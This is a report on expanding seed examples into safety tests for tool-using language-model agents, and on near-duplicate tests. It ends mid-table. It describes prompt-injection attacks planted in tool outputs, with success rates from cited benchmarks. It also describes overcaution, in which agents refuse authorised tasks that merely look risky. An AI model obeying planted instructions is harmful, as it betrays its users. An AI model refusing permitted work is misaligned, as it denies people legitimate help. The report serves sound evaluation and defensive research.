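# Expanding seed examples into safety tests for tool-using language model agents, and the problem of near-duplicate tests

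## What an agent safety test contains and why builders start from seeds

A tool-using agent is a language model that can act outside the conversation through software functions, or tools, such as those for searching a mailbox, editing a file or sending money. A safety test gives the agent a job in a simulated workplace and checks whether it does anything harmful while doing it. These tests take a lot of work to write, so many builders write a small number of examples, called seeds, and expand them by rule or with a language model into hundreds or thousands of tests. This expansion, known as augmentation, produces many tests with little effort, but tests from the same seed tend to resemble each other, and a thousand of them may provide much less information than a thousand tests that people wrote separately.

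### From chat tests to agent tests

The simplest test of a language model is a single-turn evaluation, which Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes as a prompt, a response and grading logic. An agent, however, works in a loop. It reads the instruction, then picks a tool, fills in the tool's arguments and receives a result, repeating the tool steps until it gives a final answer. The record of one run, with its messages, tool calls and results, is called the trajectory.

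The harm in a trajectory often lies in what the agent has changed by the end of it. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers funds to a stale or ambiguous account number. Its messages to the user can be polite and harmless, so a filter on its language would not catch the transfer.

*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gave 16 agents both kinds of test and found that, on average, 68.4% of results were safe without tools and 30.4% with them. The chat tests were, if anything, more hostile, because they included jailbreaks (wordings that aim to defeat a model's safety training) and most of the agent tests did not. Those models are now old, so the percentages themselves are a poor guide to how current models would score.

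Newer systems still show this contrast. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, asked models to judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, got 97.7% of these cases right. In other cases, where it had to gather the evidence itself and then take exactly one correct action, it succeeded 60.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex went from 96.5% to 52.7%. Part of the drop is expected, since a single three-way choice is easier to get right than a chain of steps that must all succeed, and the cases also differ. Even so, asking a model to judge proposed actions looks like a poor substitute for testing what it does when it has to find the facts itself.

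### The four parts of an item

An item is one test. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) represents it as $e = (x, s_0, T, J)$, where $x$ is the user's instruction, $s_0$ is the initial state of the simulated world, $T$ is the tools and the rules for what each one does to that state, and $J$ is a judge the agent cannot see. The tools and the data they act on make up the environment. The judge, or grader, may be code, a language model or a person.

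One harmless item will serve as the running example:

- Instruction: "Pay the outstanding invoice from Harlow Supplies."
- Tools: `search_email`, `list_payees` and `send_payment`.
- Initial state: the mailbox holds one unpaid invoice from Harlow Supplies, for £480, with no bank details on it. The payee list has two entries under that name, with different account numbers.
- Grader: the result is unsafe if the agent pays either entry without asking the user which one is meant.

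Agents have done badly in situations like this. Zhang and colleagues sorted their items into ten categories by the mistake each item could lead an agent to make. One category is acting when necessary information is missing, as when an agent emails "John" although the address book has several Johns. The 16 agents averaged 18.1% safe results on those items, the second-lowest of the ten categories.

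The four parts have to be consistent with each other, and a small change to one can make the test invalid. If the invoice included an account number that matched one of the two payees, the agent could tell which one to pay, and the grader above would mark a correct payment as unsafe. If `list_payees` returned only the first match, the agent would have no way to notice the ambiguity, and the builder would learn nothing about its caution from a failing mark.

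A misfit can also produce a false pass. If `send_payment` required a currency code that appeared nowhere in the environment, a careless agent would stop to ask about the currency before it could make the wrong payment. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) found this fault in *InjecAgent*, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey instructions that an outsider has planted in the content they read. About 30% of the planted instructions that GPT-4 wrote lacked details that the tools needed. An agent would have had to ask for more information, which doesn't show whether it would resist the attack. The researchers filled the gaps by hand.

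### What the grader should look at

If a builder graded the invoice item only on whether money left the account, an agent that read nothing and gave up at once would pass. For cases where the agent should not act, Lin and colleagues therefore require what they call investigated non-action, in which the agent must first complete the checks that establish why it should hold back. In the invoice item, the agent must look at the payee list before asking.

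Another shortcut is to decide that one of the two Harlow entries is the true creditor and check whether the money reached it. An agent that guesses would then pass about half the time. Lin and colleagues make the same point with the example of a refund. The agent may refund the right charge, in the right amount, without having checked that the charge was a duplicate.

Anthropic's advice seems to conflict with this. Its engineers found that graders that require a fixed sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes the designer did not foresee, and they often prefer to grade what the agent produced. A safety test can follow both views if its grader checks that the agent knew what it had to before moving any money, but leaves the order of the other steps open. Lin and colleagues built theirs roughly this way.

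Code can check whether the agent made a payment before the user answered. But a builder needs a model or a person to judge whether the agent really asked which payee the user meant, and models make mistakes at this. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader, it classified only 75.5% of 200 trajectories correctly. A smaller model that they trained on 4,000 human-labelled trajectories reached 91.5%.

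### Why builders start from seeds

All this means each test takes a lot of work to build. Anthropic developed *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool in which one model audits another, in response to the effort builders otherwise spend on environments, test cases and scoring. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effort to tight coupling: in most benchmarks the risk definition, the environment, the connection to the agent and the grader depend on one another, so covering a new risk means changing several of them at once. According to *PropensityBench* (2025), scenarios in specialised risk areas also require both domain knowledge and working tool definitions, which makes crowdsourcing impractical.

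Language models have not reliably written entire tests on their own. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2025), in *AgentHarm*, found model-written tasks poor and unrealistic. They wrote all 110 of their base tasks by hand, and a second person reviewed each one.

For some purposes a small handmade set is enough. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. But a small set can easily miss rare failures. An agent that pays the wrong supplier in one situation out of a hundred has about a 74% chance of passing thirty independent items ($0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$), but well under a one in ten thousand chance of passing a thousand. Builders who care about rare failures therefore have good reason to want the larger set, but few have the resources to write it by hand.

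When builders start from seeds, people decide what the dangerous situation is, what the safe action would be and how to recognise it, and a rule or a model then generates variants. Anthropic's experience with Petri loosely fits this division of labour, though a Petri seed is a briefing for the auditing model rather than a complete test. Its researchers found that models were weak at inventing scenarios and strategies from nothing but effective at turning one seed into a set of similar variants. Feng and colleagues compose their cases from categories of risk, attack and environment instead of starting from hand-written seeds.

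### Seeds, variants and families

A builder could use the Harlow item as the seed and ask a language model, called the generator, for forty-nine new versions, called variants. In one variant, the supplier is a printing firm. In another, the sum is ten times larger, or the user is about to board a train and wants the matter settled. The seed and its variants form a family of fifty items. The variants usually reuse the seed's grader with the names changed, so a mistake in that grader can affect all fifty.

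A variant can also change the right answer. If the builder deletes the second payee, the agent should make the payment. Without such variants in the set, an agent that never pays anybody would get full marks. Excessive caution is a real risk. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 99.5% for safety on unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky.

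From seed to published score, the work usually runs in this order:

1. Write the seeds, or collect them from real failures and older benchmarks.
2. Generate variants, by rule or with a generator.
3. Check that each variant is still a valid test. One useful device is a reference solution, a known correct run that the grader must pass; Lin and colleagues supply one for each of their 656 cases.
4. Remove near-duplicates, meaning items that test almost the same thing whether or not the wording matches. Feng and colleagues, for instance, compare the kind of risk, the resource at stake, the intended change and the context in which it happens.
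5. Measure diversity (how much the items differ from one another) and coverage (how much of the range of unsafe behaviour outside the set they represent).
6. Run the agents. Their behaviour varies from run to run, so Lin and colleagues ran every case three times. Repeated runs give a steadier result for each item and add no new items.
7. Report the score, along with the number of items behind it.

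In practice, some of these steps repeat. For example, Yang and colleagues send each rejected variant back to the generator with comments, or draw a new one.

### How large the sets are

Zhang and colleagues compare the sizes of nine agent safety benchmarks. ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools, has 144 items, InjecAgent has 1,054, and their own Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000. Some later benchmarks are larger. The table lists each total and what it was built from.

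| Benchmark | Items | What lies behind the total | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu | 144 | 36 environments | Zhang and colleagues |
| AgentHarm | 440 | 110 base tasks, each in four forms | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 17 user tasks, each paired with the same 62 planted instructions | Zhan and colleagues |
| VERA-Bench | 1,600 | 124 risk categories, three test settings | Feng and colleagues |
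| Agent-SafetyBench | 2,000 | 349 environments | Zhang and colleagues |
| AgentBoundary | 4,000 | 1,000 families of four | Yang and colleagues |

The totals are hard to compare. InjecAgent has seven times as many items as ToolEmu, but it draws on ToolEmu's collection of tools, and its 1,054 items are combinations of just 79 separately written pieces (17 user tasks and 62 planted instructions). AgentBoundary has nearly four times as many items as InjecAgent, and they come from a thousand families. Agent-SafetyBench took some of its items from six earlier datasets, including ToolEmu and InjecAgent, so anyone who ran all three and reported 3,198 items would count some material twice.

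The invoice family raises the same problem on a small scale. If an agent pays without asking in forty of the fifty Harlow items, it scores 20% safe, whether the builder has found forty separate weaknesses or a single habit of ignoring duplicate names that showed up forty times. To tell which, a reader needs to know how strongly results agree among items that share a seed, and the total number of items does not show that.

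## Variants made by rewriting or recombining seeds

What the builder changes to make the variants largely determines how closely results agree within a family. The methods that take the least work keep the seed's situation or reuse parts of it. A builder can reword the instruction, add or remove detail, combine pieces of several seeds, or change the one fact that decides which action is safe.

### Rewording

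The builder rewords a seed by changing the instruction and keeping the tools, data and grader the same. "Pay the outstanding invoice from Harlow Supplies" could become "Please settle what we owe Harlow Supplies" or "Harlow's invoice is still open, can you take care of it?" The agent should still ask which payee is meant. These variants test only whether the agent's caution depends on the user's wording.

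To make variants from a template, the builder writes a sentence with gaps for the verb, the adjective and the supplier, and a program fills the gaps from lists. Three verbs, two adjectives and five suppliers give thirty instructions, but the builder must also add each new supplier's name to the mailbox and the payee list. An early precedent was CheckList (2020), a method for testing language software. It filled templates from word lists and checked that the output stayed the same after changes that should not affect it.

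A language model can paraphrase more freely and produce more varied sentences, but it can also change the meaning. Suppose the model writes "Pay Harlow Supplies at their usual account". If the mailbox holds a receipt for an earlier payment, a careful agent could work out which account is meant and pay it, but the original grader would mark the payment unsafe.

Wording can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, tested agents on planted instructions, the same kind of attack that InjecAgent covers. They gave GPT-4o the same attacker goals in four phrasings, and success rates differed widely. The attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases when the planted message referred to the user in general terms, but in only 23.2% when it used the wrong name for the user.

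The same change can also have opposite effects on two models. Zhan and colleagues ran InjecAgent a second time with the same sentence added before every planted instruction. GPT-4 then followed the planted instructions in 47.0% of valid runs, up from 23.6%, while Claude 2's rate fell from 11.4% to 3.4%. They suggest that the sentence can make an attack more effective but can also alert the agent to it.

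In both experiments, the reworded text was an attack, and attackers choose their words to persuade. So the results probably overstate how much rewording matters in an honest user's request, such as changing "pay" to "settle".

If an agent treats all thirty wordings of the Harlow request the same way, the builder learns little more than the seed would have shown. If it asks in twenty-nine and pays in one, the variants reveal a weakness that the seed alone would probably have missed. This weakness is easy to overlook in an average, because 29 out of 30 is 97% safe. Debenedetti and colleagues also used a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds on an item if any of the four phrasings works, and this raised the success rate by another 10%. The stricter count seems better for a reworded family when a single wrong payment would be serious.

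### Adding or removing detail

Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote ten base tasks in each of 11 categories of harm, then expanded these 110 into AgentHarm's 440 tasks by varying how much help the instruction gives. Each base task has a detailed form, which gives the agent more specific steps, and an open-ended form, which omits some details and leaves the agent to work them out. Each form appears with and without a hint, a single sentence at the end that names the tool to call first.

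The Harlow seed could go through the same treatment:

- Detailed: "Find the unpaid invoice from Harlow Supplies in my email, look the supplier up in the payee list, and send the payment."
- Detailed with a hint: the same, followed by "You must call `search_email` first."
- Open-ended: "Pay what we owe Harlow Supplies."
- Open-ended with a hint: the same short request, followed by the same hint.

The four forms differ in difficulty but add no new harm, so a fraud task with a hint still tests the same fraud. In the examples Andriushchenko and colleagues print, the detailed and open-ended forms even use the same tools and grading function, which is part of why this method takes so little work.

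The extra forms are still useful because a low score on AgentHarm can mean either that the agent refused or that it tried and failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, often invented arguments for its tools, or called several tools at once when each needed the previous one's result. If an agent fails the open-ended form but completes the same task with a hint, it probably failed the first time because it needed help getting started. A builder who saw only the open-ended score might mistake that failure for a refusal.

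Andriushchenko and colleagues give both the base total of 110 tasks and the augmented total of 440 in their abstract, so readers can see how many tasks are variants. They also give both totals when they compare AgentHarm with specialised benchmarks of 10 to 30 tasks. The base total is fairer for that comparison because the other 330 tasks add no new harms.

Adding detail to a request is riskier when the danger lies in the environment, because the detail can lead the agent to it. In AgentHarm the harm is in the request itself, so naming the first tool doesn't reveal anything the agent needs to notice. In the Harlow item the danger is in the payee list, and the detailed form above sends the agent there. A careless agent that would not otherwise have looked might now see the two entries and ask. Both forms test whether the agent reacts to an ambiguity it sees, but the open-ended form also tests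 whether it checks the list unprompted, so a builder who averages the two scores can't tell which skill is missing.

### Crossing lists

Crossing produces the largest sets for the least writing. The builder writes two lists of parts and combines every entry in one with every entry in the other. For the invoice example, one list might hold five payment jobs, such as paying an invoice, refunding a customer and reimbursing a colleague. The other might hold four complications in the payee list, such as two entries with the same name or an account marked as closed. These nine parts give twenty items, and doubling both lists gives eighty items from eighteen parts. In general, $m + n$ parts give $m \times n$ items.

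For each user task in InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reply that the agent's tool would return, with a gap in a field that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the text of a product review. They then inserted each of the 62 planted instructions into each of the 17 replies.

AgentDojo pairs user tasks with attacker goals in a similar way, but only within the same simulated workplace:

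| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Crossing all 97 tasks with all 27 goals would have given 2,619 items, but many would have made no sense. For example, an agent with only Slack's tools cannot make a bank transfer, even if it is tricked into trying.

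Each new attacker goal in AgentDojo's Workspace environment adds forty items, so seven such goals would take the total from 629 to 909. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo as having over 900 combinations, so it seems to have grown since 2024. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark of planted instructions, keeps AgentDojo's division into user tasks and injected tasks.

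Crossing user tasks with attacker goals can show how the two interact, which a list of separate attacks cannot. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence in which the agent chooses the tools it will need before it reads any outside content. Attacks then succeeded only 7.5% of the time. But the defence cannot help when the tools for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, as in 17% of the items. Whether they are enough depends on the pair, so a builder who tried every attacker goal with the same user task could easily have missed this weakness.

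The drawback is that reusing parts also repeats results. One attacker goal in the Travel environment required two unrelated harmful actions, and GPT-4o often completed one but never both. The goal appears with all twenty Travel tasks, so it contributed twenty identical results to the total. In the Slack environment, attacks on the same model succeeded 92% of the time. AgentDojo's overall attack success rate therefore depends heavily on how many user tasks each environment has, because each goal counts once for every user task in its environment.

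Zhan and colleagues measured which of their two lists, user tasks or planted instructions, was more strongly associated with attack success. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). For attacks that harm the user directly, the association was 0.28 for the user task and 0.18 for the planted instruction. For attacks that steal data, it was 0.31 and 0.20. They also found that attacks worked more often when the outsider controlled a field with room for free text, such as the body of a social media post, than when the field was something like the name of a calendar event. They attribute this to planted instructions blending in better in free text.

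InjecAgent's 17 user tasks affected the outcome more than its 62 planted instructions did. Writing another 62 planted instructions would have doubled the benchmark to 2,108 items, but with the same 17 user tasks. More user tasks would probably have taught the researchers more, but these were hard to find because only 17 of the 330 tools they started from returned content that an outsider could alter.

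Crossed items also belong to two families. Each InjecAgent item shares its user task with 61 others and its planted instruction with 16 others. If a builder groups the items by user task alone, items with the same planted instruction will be in different groups.

### Minimal pairs

Rewording, changing the detail and crossing can all leave the safe action unchanged, but a minimal pair changes it on purpose. The two items look alike and differ in the one fact that decides what the agent should do. The Harlow seed and the variant without the second payee form such a pair. They share the same instruction, mailbox and tools, but the builder has to write a new rule for the grader.

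Only an agent that uses the payee list can reliably pass both items, so it makes sense to score them as a pair. Their texts are so similar that an automatic duplicate filter may delete one.

AgentHarm has a looser version of this. For each harmful task, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless one on the same topic to test whether an agent can do that kind of work at all. GPT-4o scored 48.4% on the harmful tasks, 90.1% on those it did not refuse, and 89.9% on the harmless tasks it did not refuse. Nearly all its lost marks therefore seem to come from refusals. However, some of the harmless versions use different tools, so harmfulness is not the only difference within those pairs.

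AgentBoundary keeps the tools the same and varies two things separately: whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. Each seed therefore leads to four items, which Yang and colleagues call siblings. A harmless version for the Harlow seed could look like this:

| Instruction | One Harlow entry in the payee list | Two Harlow entries |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay the outstanding invoice from Harlow Supplies." | Pay | Ask first |
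| "Fire £480 out of the account to Harlow Supplies right now." | Pay | Ask first |

The agent should change its behaviour between the columns and keep it the same between the rows.

In AgentBoundary, the unauthorised tasks are harmful. The generator starts from a harmful task and strengthens it if it does not end in a concrete harmful action. It then writes the closest safe task it can by removing the harmful ending or making it authorised. It also disguises the harmful task as routine office work while keeping the action the same. Finally, it adds alarming language to the safe task without changing what the agent has to do.

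One of the published families consists of four variants of an invoice task, all with the same vendor, amount and budget log. In the two safe variants, the agent adds a mock invoice to a log in an isolated test environment, while in the two harmful ones it falsifies the company's real records. An agent that judged by vocabulary would misclassify both the alarming safe variant, which uses words like "fabricated" and "manipulated", and the disguised harmful one, which mentions preparing for an audit.

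#### How well the families held up

People then checked 2,787 families. The lowest pass rate was 97.0%, for whether the siblings share the same scene, and the highest was 99.7%, for whether the wording is natural. The intended contrast between a safe task that looks risky and a harmful task that looks routine had a pass rate of 98.0%.

These rates are for single judgments, and a family has to pass several. Annotators made three judgments per family on the shared scene, and 254 of 8,358 failed. If all three failed in each affected family, about 85 families (3%) were affected. If each failure fell in a different family, 254 families (9%) were. Even the higher figure is good for model-written material, but a family with one bad sibling can't be used for the comparison it was built for.

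#### What the comparison shows

Yang and colleagues ran 17 configurations of models and agent software on 1,000 of the families. GPT-5.5 scored high on safety for unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. If the two scores came from separate benchmarks, the low completion rate might only mean that the authorised tasks were longer or needed tools that the model used badly. Tasks within a family have roughly the same topic, tools and workflow, so these explanations are much weaker.

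Matching also lets the researchers compare results within each family. In 16 of the 17 configurations, the most common failure within a family was that the agent handled the harmful task safely but did not complete the authorised one. Separate averages for the harmful and authorised tasks cannot show whether these successes and failures fall in the same families.

The two siblings in the headline comparison, however, differ both in permission and in how risky they look. Measuring how much the alarming language alone lowers the score requires the score on the authorised task that looks routine, which the results tables do not report separately. They do report the completion rate over all four siblings, counting safe handling of a harmful task as completion, and this gives a lower bound on the missing score.

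For Claude Opus 4.8 the overall rate is 80.3%, so the four scores add up to about 321, assuming that each sibling has roughly the same number of valid results. Its score on the risky-looking authorised tasks is 40.4%. Even if it scored a perfect 100% on both harmful siblings, it must have completed about 81% of the routine-looking authorised tasks:

$$4 \times 80.3 - 40.4 - 100 - 100 = 80.8$$

Alarming language alone therefore lowered Opus's score by at least forty percentage points. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives a lower bound of only 35%, about six points above its score of 28.7%, so it does not show how much of that model's failure was due to caution and how much to inability.

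Another experiment suggests that caution played a large part. Yang and colleagues added a small trained model that edits the agent's reasoning before each action. GPT-5.5 then completed 57.8% of the same risky-looking authorised tasks, so it was evidently able to do many of the tasks it had failed before. Its safety on the routine-looking unauthorised tasks stayed at 99.5%. Two versions of Qwen3.8-27B showed a similar contrast without the add-on. The standard version completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorised tasks, and an "uncensored" version completed 90.2%. However, the uncensored version was also much less safe on the disguised harmful tasks, scoring 66.4% against the standard version's 97.4%.

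The completion scores depend on a model's rating of how helpful each run was, from 0 to 3, with 2 as the pass mark. When more than one person rated the same run, their helpfulness scores matched exactly only 49.6% of the time and were within one point 68.2% of the time. Small differences between agents on AgentBoundary therefore don't mean much, though a gap of forty points on matched tasks is harder to attribute to disagreement over scoring.

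### The four methods compared

The table sets out what each method needs, what it can test and how it applies to the Harlow seed.

| Method | What goes in | What changes | What stays fixed | Question it can answer | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | One seed, with a template or a generator | The phrasing of the instruction | Environment, safe action, grader | Does behaviour depend on phrasing? | "Settle what we owe Harlow Supplies" |
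| Adding or removing detail | One seed | How much help the instruction gives | The harm and usually the grader | Did the agent hold back, or could it not do the task? | A hint to call `search_email` first |
| Crossing lists | Two lists of parts | Which parts appear together | The parts themselves | Which combinations cause failures? | Five payment jobs with four payee problems |
| Minimal pairs | One seed and the fact that decides the safe action | That fact, and with it the right answer | Tools, workflow and most of the text | Does the agent respond to the fact that matters? | One Harlow entry or two |

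## New scenarios written by a language model from seeds

A language model can also use the seed only as an example of a good test and write a whole new situation, with its own instruction, tools, data and grader. Given the Harlow item, the model might write a test set in a hotel, where the user asks the agent to cancel Mr Patel's booking and the system holds two bookings under that name. This would test whether an agent that pays the wrong Harlow also cancels the wrong booking or makes the mistake only with payees, which rewording the invoice request cannot test.

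New scenarios need more checking than reworded ones, because the seed's tools and grader no longer fit. Language models also tend to repeat situations, so a builder who asks for a thousand scenarios may get many versions of a few dozen.

### The generation loop

The usual method is a loop:

1. Choose one or more seeds to put in the prompt as examples.
2. State the constraints, such as the kind of harm to test and the output format.
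3. Sample a candidate item from the generator.
4. Parse it: a program splits the text into instruction, tools, initial state and grader, and rejects anything it cannot read.
5. Compare the candidate with the items already in the pool, and add it if it is valid and different enough.
6. Repeat until the pool is large enough. New items can now serve as examples too.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), an influential early version of this approach, produced training data rather than tests. It used GPT-3 to expand 175 tasks written by the researchers and their labmates into 52,445 instructions. Each prompt showed the model six of the human-written tasks and, to promote diversity, two that it had generated earlier.

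A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares it with their lengths. In its common balanced form, for texts of $m$ and $n$ words that share $L$ words in order, the score is

$$\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

"Pay the outstanding invoice from Harlow Supplies" and "Pay the outstanding invoice from Denby Printing" share five of their seven words, so they score 0.71 and the filter rejects the second. "Settle what we owe Harlow Supplies" shares only two words with the original and scores 0.31, so the filter accepts it, although it is the same test. The filter keeps requests with nearly identical wording out of the pool, but it misses near-duplicates that are worded differently.

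*SeRL* (2025), a method for training models when data is limited, still uses the 0.7 threshold, alongside filters for length and difficulty. The difficulty filter samples several answers to each instruction and drops the instruction if the answers agree too much or too little. Such a filter would be risky in a safety test, because dropping every item that agents reliably pass would make those agents look more dangerous than they are.

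Self-Instruct also shows that a plausible request is easier to write than a complete, correct item. When one of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-3's results, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the results had a valid instruction, input and output. Wang and colleagues argue that partly wrong examples can still be useful for training, but in a test, a wrong grader gives a wrong result. Current generators make far fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3 did, but they still have to get several parts right at once.

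The generator also favoured one answer. When GPT-3 wrote examples for detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. The researchers fixed this by generating the answer first and then an input to match. For the invoice task, a builder could first decide whether the agent should pay or ask, then have the generator write a payee list that makes that answer correct. Without this step, a generator asked to write safety tests might make almost every payment dangerous, and the tests would reward excessive caution.

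### How Agent-SafetyBench fixed two faults

Zhang and colleagues wanted Agent-SafetyBench to have 250 items in each of eight risk categories, or 2,000 in total. They took 876 from older material, rewriting vague cases, dropping those that were too similar to others and giving all the environments a common format. These include 200 chat items made by combining 50 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates. Some categories, such as disrupting the normal working of a service, still had too few items, so they used GPT-4o to help produce the other 1,124.

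At first, GPT-4o was shown one randomly chosen case and asked to write a new one. The new cases covered a narrow range of topics, and many did not clearly lead an agent into unsafe behaviour.

To widen the topics, they had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro propose 300 new environment names. The prompt asked for twenty names at a time and listed those already in use so that the models would not repeat them. Each request for a test case then specified one of the new environments, picked at random. If the example is the Harlow item and the required environment is a hotel booking system, the generator can't just write another invoice case.

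To make the cases more clearly dangerous, they had GPT-4o write out the risky actions it expected from the agent. In one example, the agent searches the user's email and then opens an unknown link in a message. They first added similar descriptions to the existing cases so that the examples in the prompt would include them. For the hotel item, the description might be "The agent looks up Mr Patel, finds two bookings and cancels the first." Once the generator has written this, it is more likely to put a second booking in the system. A reviewer can also use the description to check whether the mistake is possible with the tools provided.

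The prompt had rules for other common faults as well:

- The user's request must not be openly malicious, because the agent would easily spot it.
- Files must contain realistic text rather than a placeholder saying that they hold a secret plan.
- The agent must be able to find any detail that a tool needs, such as a file name. InjecAgent's generated instructions often failed on this point.

Zhang and colleagues report that requiring new environments greatly improved diversity, but they present this as an observation, without before-and-after measurements. They also reviewed and revised every case by hand, so the quality of the finished benchmark reflects their editing as well as the better prompts.

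Only 68 of the benchmark's 349 environments have similar tools in earlier benchmarks, and some, such as MindCloning and PersonalizedDreamWeaver, currently have no real-world use. Zhang and colleagues include them because agents may one day work in such settings. For a builder who wants to know whether an agent can be trusted with supplier payments today, these environments add variety but little relevant evidence.

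### Why generators repeat themselves

The example in the prompt is one likely cause of the narrow topics. Language models continue the patterns they see, so an invoice case makes suppliers, payments and account numbers more likely in the next item. Examples also had a strong effect in tests of *Bloom*, an open-source evaluation tool (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). When models wrote questions to test for political bias, adding politically charged examples to the prompt produced charged questions at both ends of the political spectrum.

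Training probably contributes too. Developers tune language models on people's judgments of which answers are better, and people tend to prefer familiar answers. A tuned model therefore often gives a few typical answers much more frequently than others. If a builder repeatedly asks it for a risky office task, it may keep writing about emails sent to the wrong person. Each of these can be a good test, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time may not notice the repetition.

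Generating more items is an inefficient remedy. If situation $i$ has probability $p_i$ each time, the expected number of different situations in $n$ independent samples is

$$\sum_i \left(1-(1-p_i)^n\right)$$

Suppose a generator chooses among twenty possible situations. If they are equally likely, fifty samples will contain about 18.5 of them on average. If the generator picks one situation 81% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, fifty samples will contain only about 8.5. Five hundred samples from the second generator would contain nearly all twenty, but about 405 of the samples would describe the same situation.

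Drawing the environment at random from a list works better because the generator no longer chooses it. But the environments can then be only as varied as the list, and if a model wrote the list, the environments it generates most often may reappear there. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by using three models and showing them the names already used.

Using more than one generator also seems worthwhile. In the political-bias experiment, Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried. Giving the generator web search also made the questions mostly neutral, but more reasoning time made no meaningful difference. These were single questions for a chatbot, so the effect on agent scenarios could be larger or smaller.

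A builder can also change the examples between rounds. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), a variant of Self-Instruct, replaces some of the seeds each time, using records from the training run to choose the new ones. Test builders have no training run, but they could choose seeds from parts of the set that have few items. A simpler option is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. But this often varies the wording more than the situation, and high settings make the parts of an item less likely to fit together.

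### Archives with one item per cell

Another remedy is to limit how many items of each kind the set can hold. Agent-SafetyBench's quota of 250 items per risk category does this loosely. A stricter method is to keep only one item in each cell of a grid of categories, called an archive. Rainbow Teaming (2024) used this approach to find prompts that make chat models misbehave. The generator rewrites an existing prompt to fit a chosen cell, then a judge model compares the result with the prompt already there, and the more effective one stays.

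A small archive for office tasks might look like this:

| | Payments | Bookings | File sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two records match the name | Two payees called Harlow Supplies | Two bookings for Mr Patel | Two folders called "Accounts" |
| The record is out of date | A supplier's closed account | A booking the guest has since moved | A mailing list with a former employee on it |
| The action needs approval | A payment above the user's limit | A refund that a manager must agree to | A report marked "internal only" |

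All fifty items in the Harlow family from earlier in the report would compete for the top-left cell, except any variants that changed the safe action. The builder can also use the empty cells to see what to generate next.

The grid controls only the features that the builder named. If the generator writes all nine items about a user rushing to catch a train, the archive will not detect the repetition. An archive that keeps the items most likely to make an agent fail can show whether the agent has a weakness in each cell, but the agent's average result on those items is a poor measure of how often it fails in ordinary use. If the builder chose those items by testing them on one particular agent, the set will also be unfairly harder on that agent than on others.

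### Putting more detail in the seeds

Builders can also rely less on the generator by writing more seeds and putting more into each. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SABER* for a benchmark of coding agents. In one task, the agent has to free up disk space, and the quick way deletes shared files. The researchers wrote 455 seeds based on public security incidents and on cases from software development and operations. Each seed set out the user's request, the layout of the project, the unsafe path and the safe resolution. A language model helped fill in details such as file names and commands only after people had decided what the danger was.

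A different researcher was in charge of each of the three stages of the work, to reduce the chance that one person's habits would affect the whole set:

1. Write the 455 seeds.
2. Turn them into working tasks. Of the 455, 432 kept their original design, and 23 needed a new objective or a different risk. The team then added 261 tasks by expanding existing seeds. For 89 of these, they used a template again with new details. For the other 172, they combined a template with new project files, tools or working contexts.
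3. Review all 716 tasks. The reviewer revised 501 of them and had to rebuild six.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that 687 of the final tasks (95.9%) kept their original objective and risk. But the reviewer had to correct 501 tasks (70%), even though people had specified the safe and unsafe paths in advance. Many of these corrections may have been small, since 495 of the 501 tasks kept their objective and risk. Some, though, fixed faults in how tasks ran and how the benchmark judged them, so a good seed does not guarantee a working test.

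Expansion also changed the mix of tasks in the benchmark. Tasks in which the agent may choose a risky shortcut, with no attacker involved, rose from 20% of the seeds to 26% of the final set. On average, models caused harm in 68.3% of these tasks and in 82.5% of those where the project files contained a warning. If the added tasks were about as hard as the originals, the change in mix moved the overall average by less than half a percentage point. A more uneven expansion could have moved it noticeably without any change in the agents.

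*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) took expansion further by combining 65 scenarios with nine types of risk to get 570 cases. One model-driven agent writes the instruction, another reads it and writes the tools, and a third reads both and writes the criteria for passing. In one case, which resembles the Harlow item, the user wants theatre tickets for "the product leads" but never names them, and tells the agent to log in with the office credentials although several accounts exist. To pass, the agent must notice both ambiguities before it tries to book.

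Because the model writes each part with the earlier parts in its context, the criteria are more likely to match the tools. But a mistake in the instruction can spread to every part after it. Human reviewers therefore check each case and send back any that fail, with a short comment, for another attempt.

The table shows how far each project stretched its seeds.

| Project | Starting material | Result | Results per starting item |
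|---|---|---|---|
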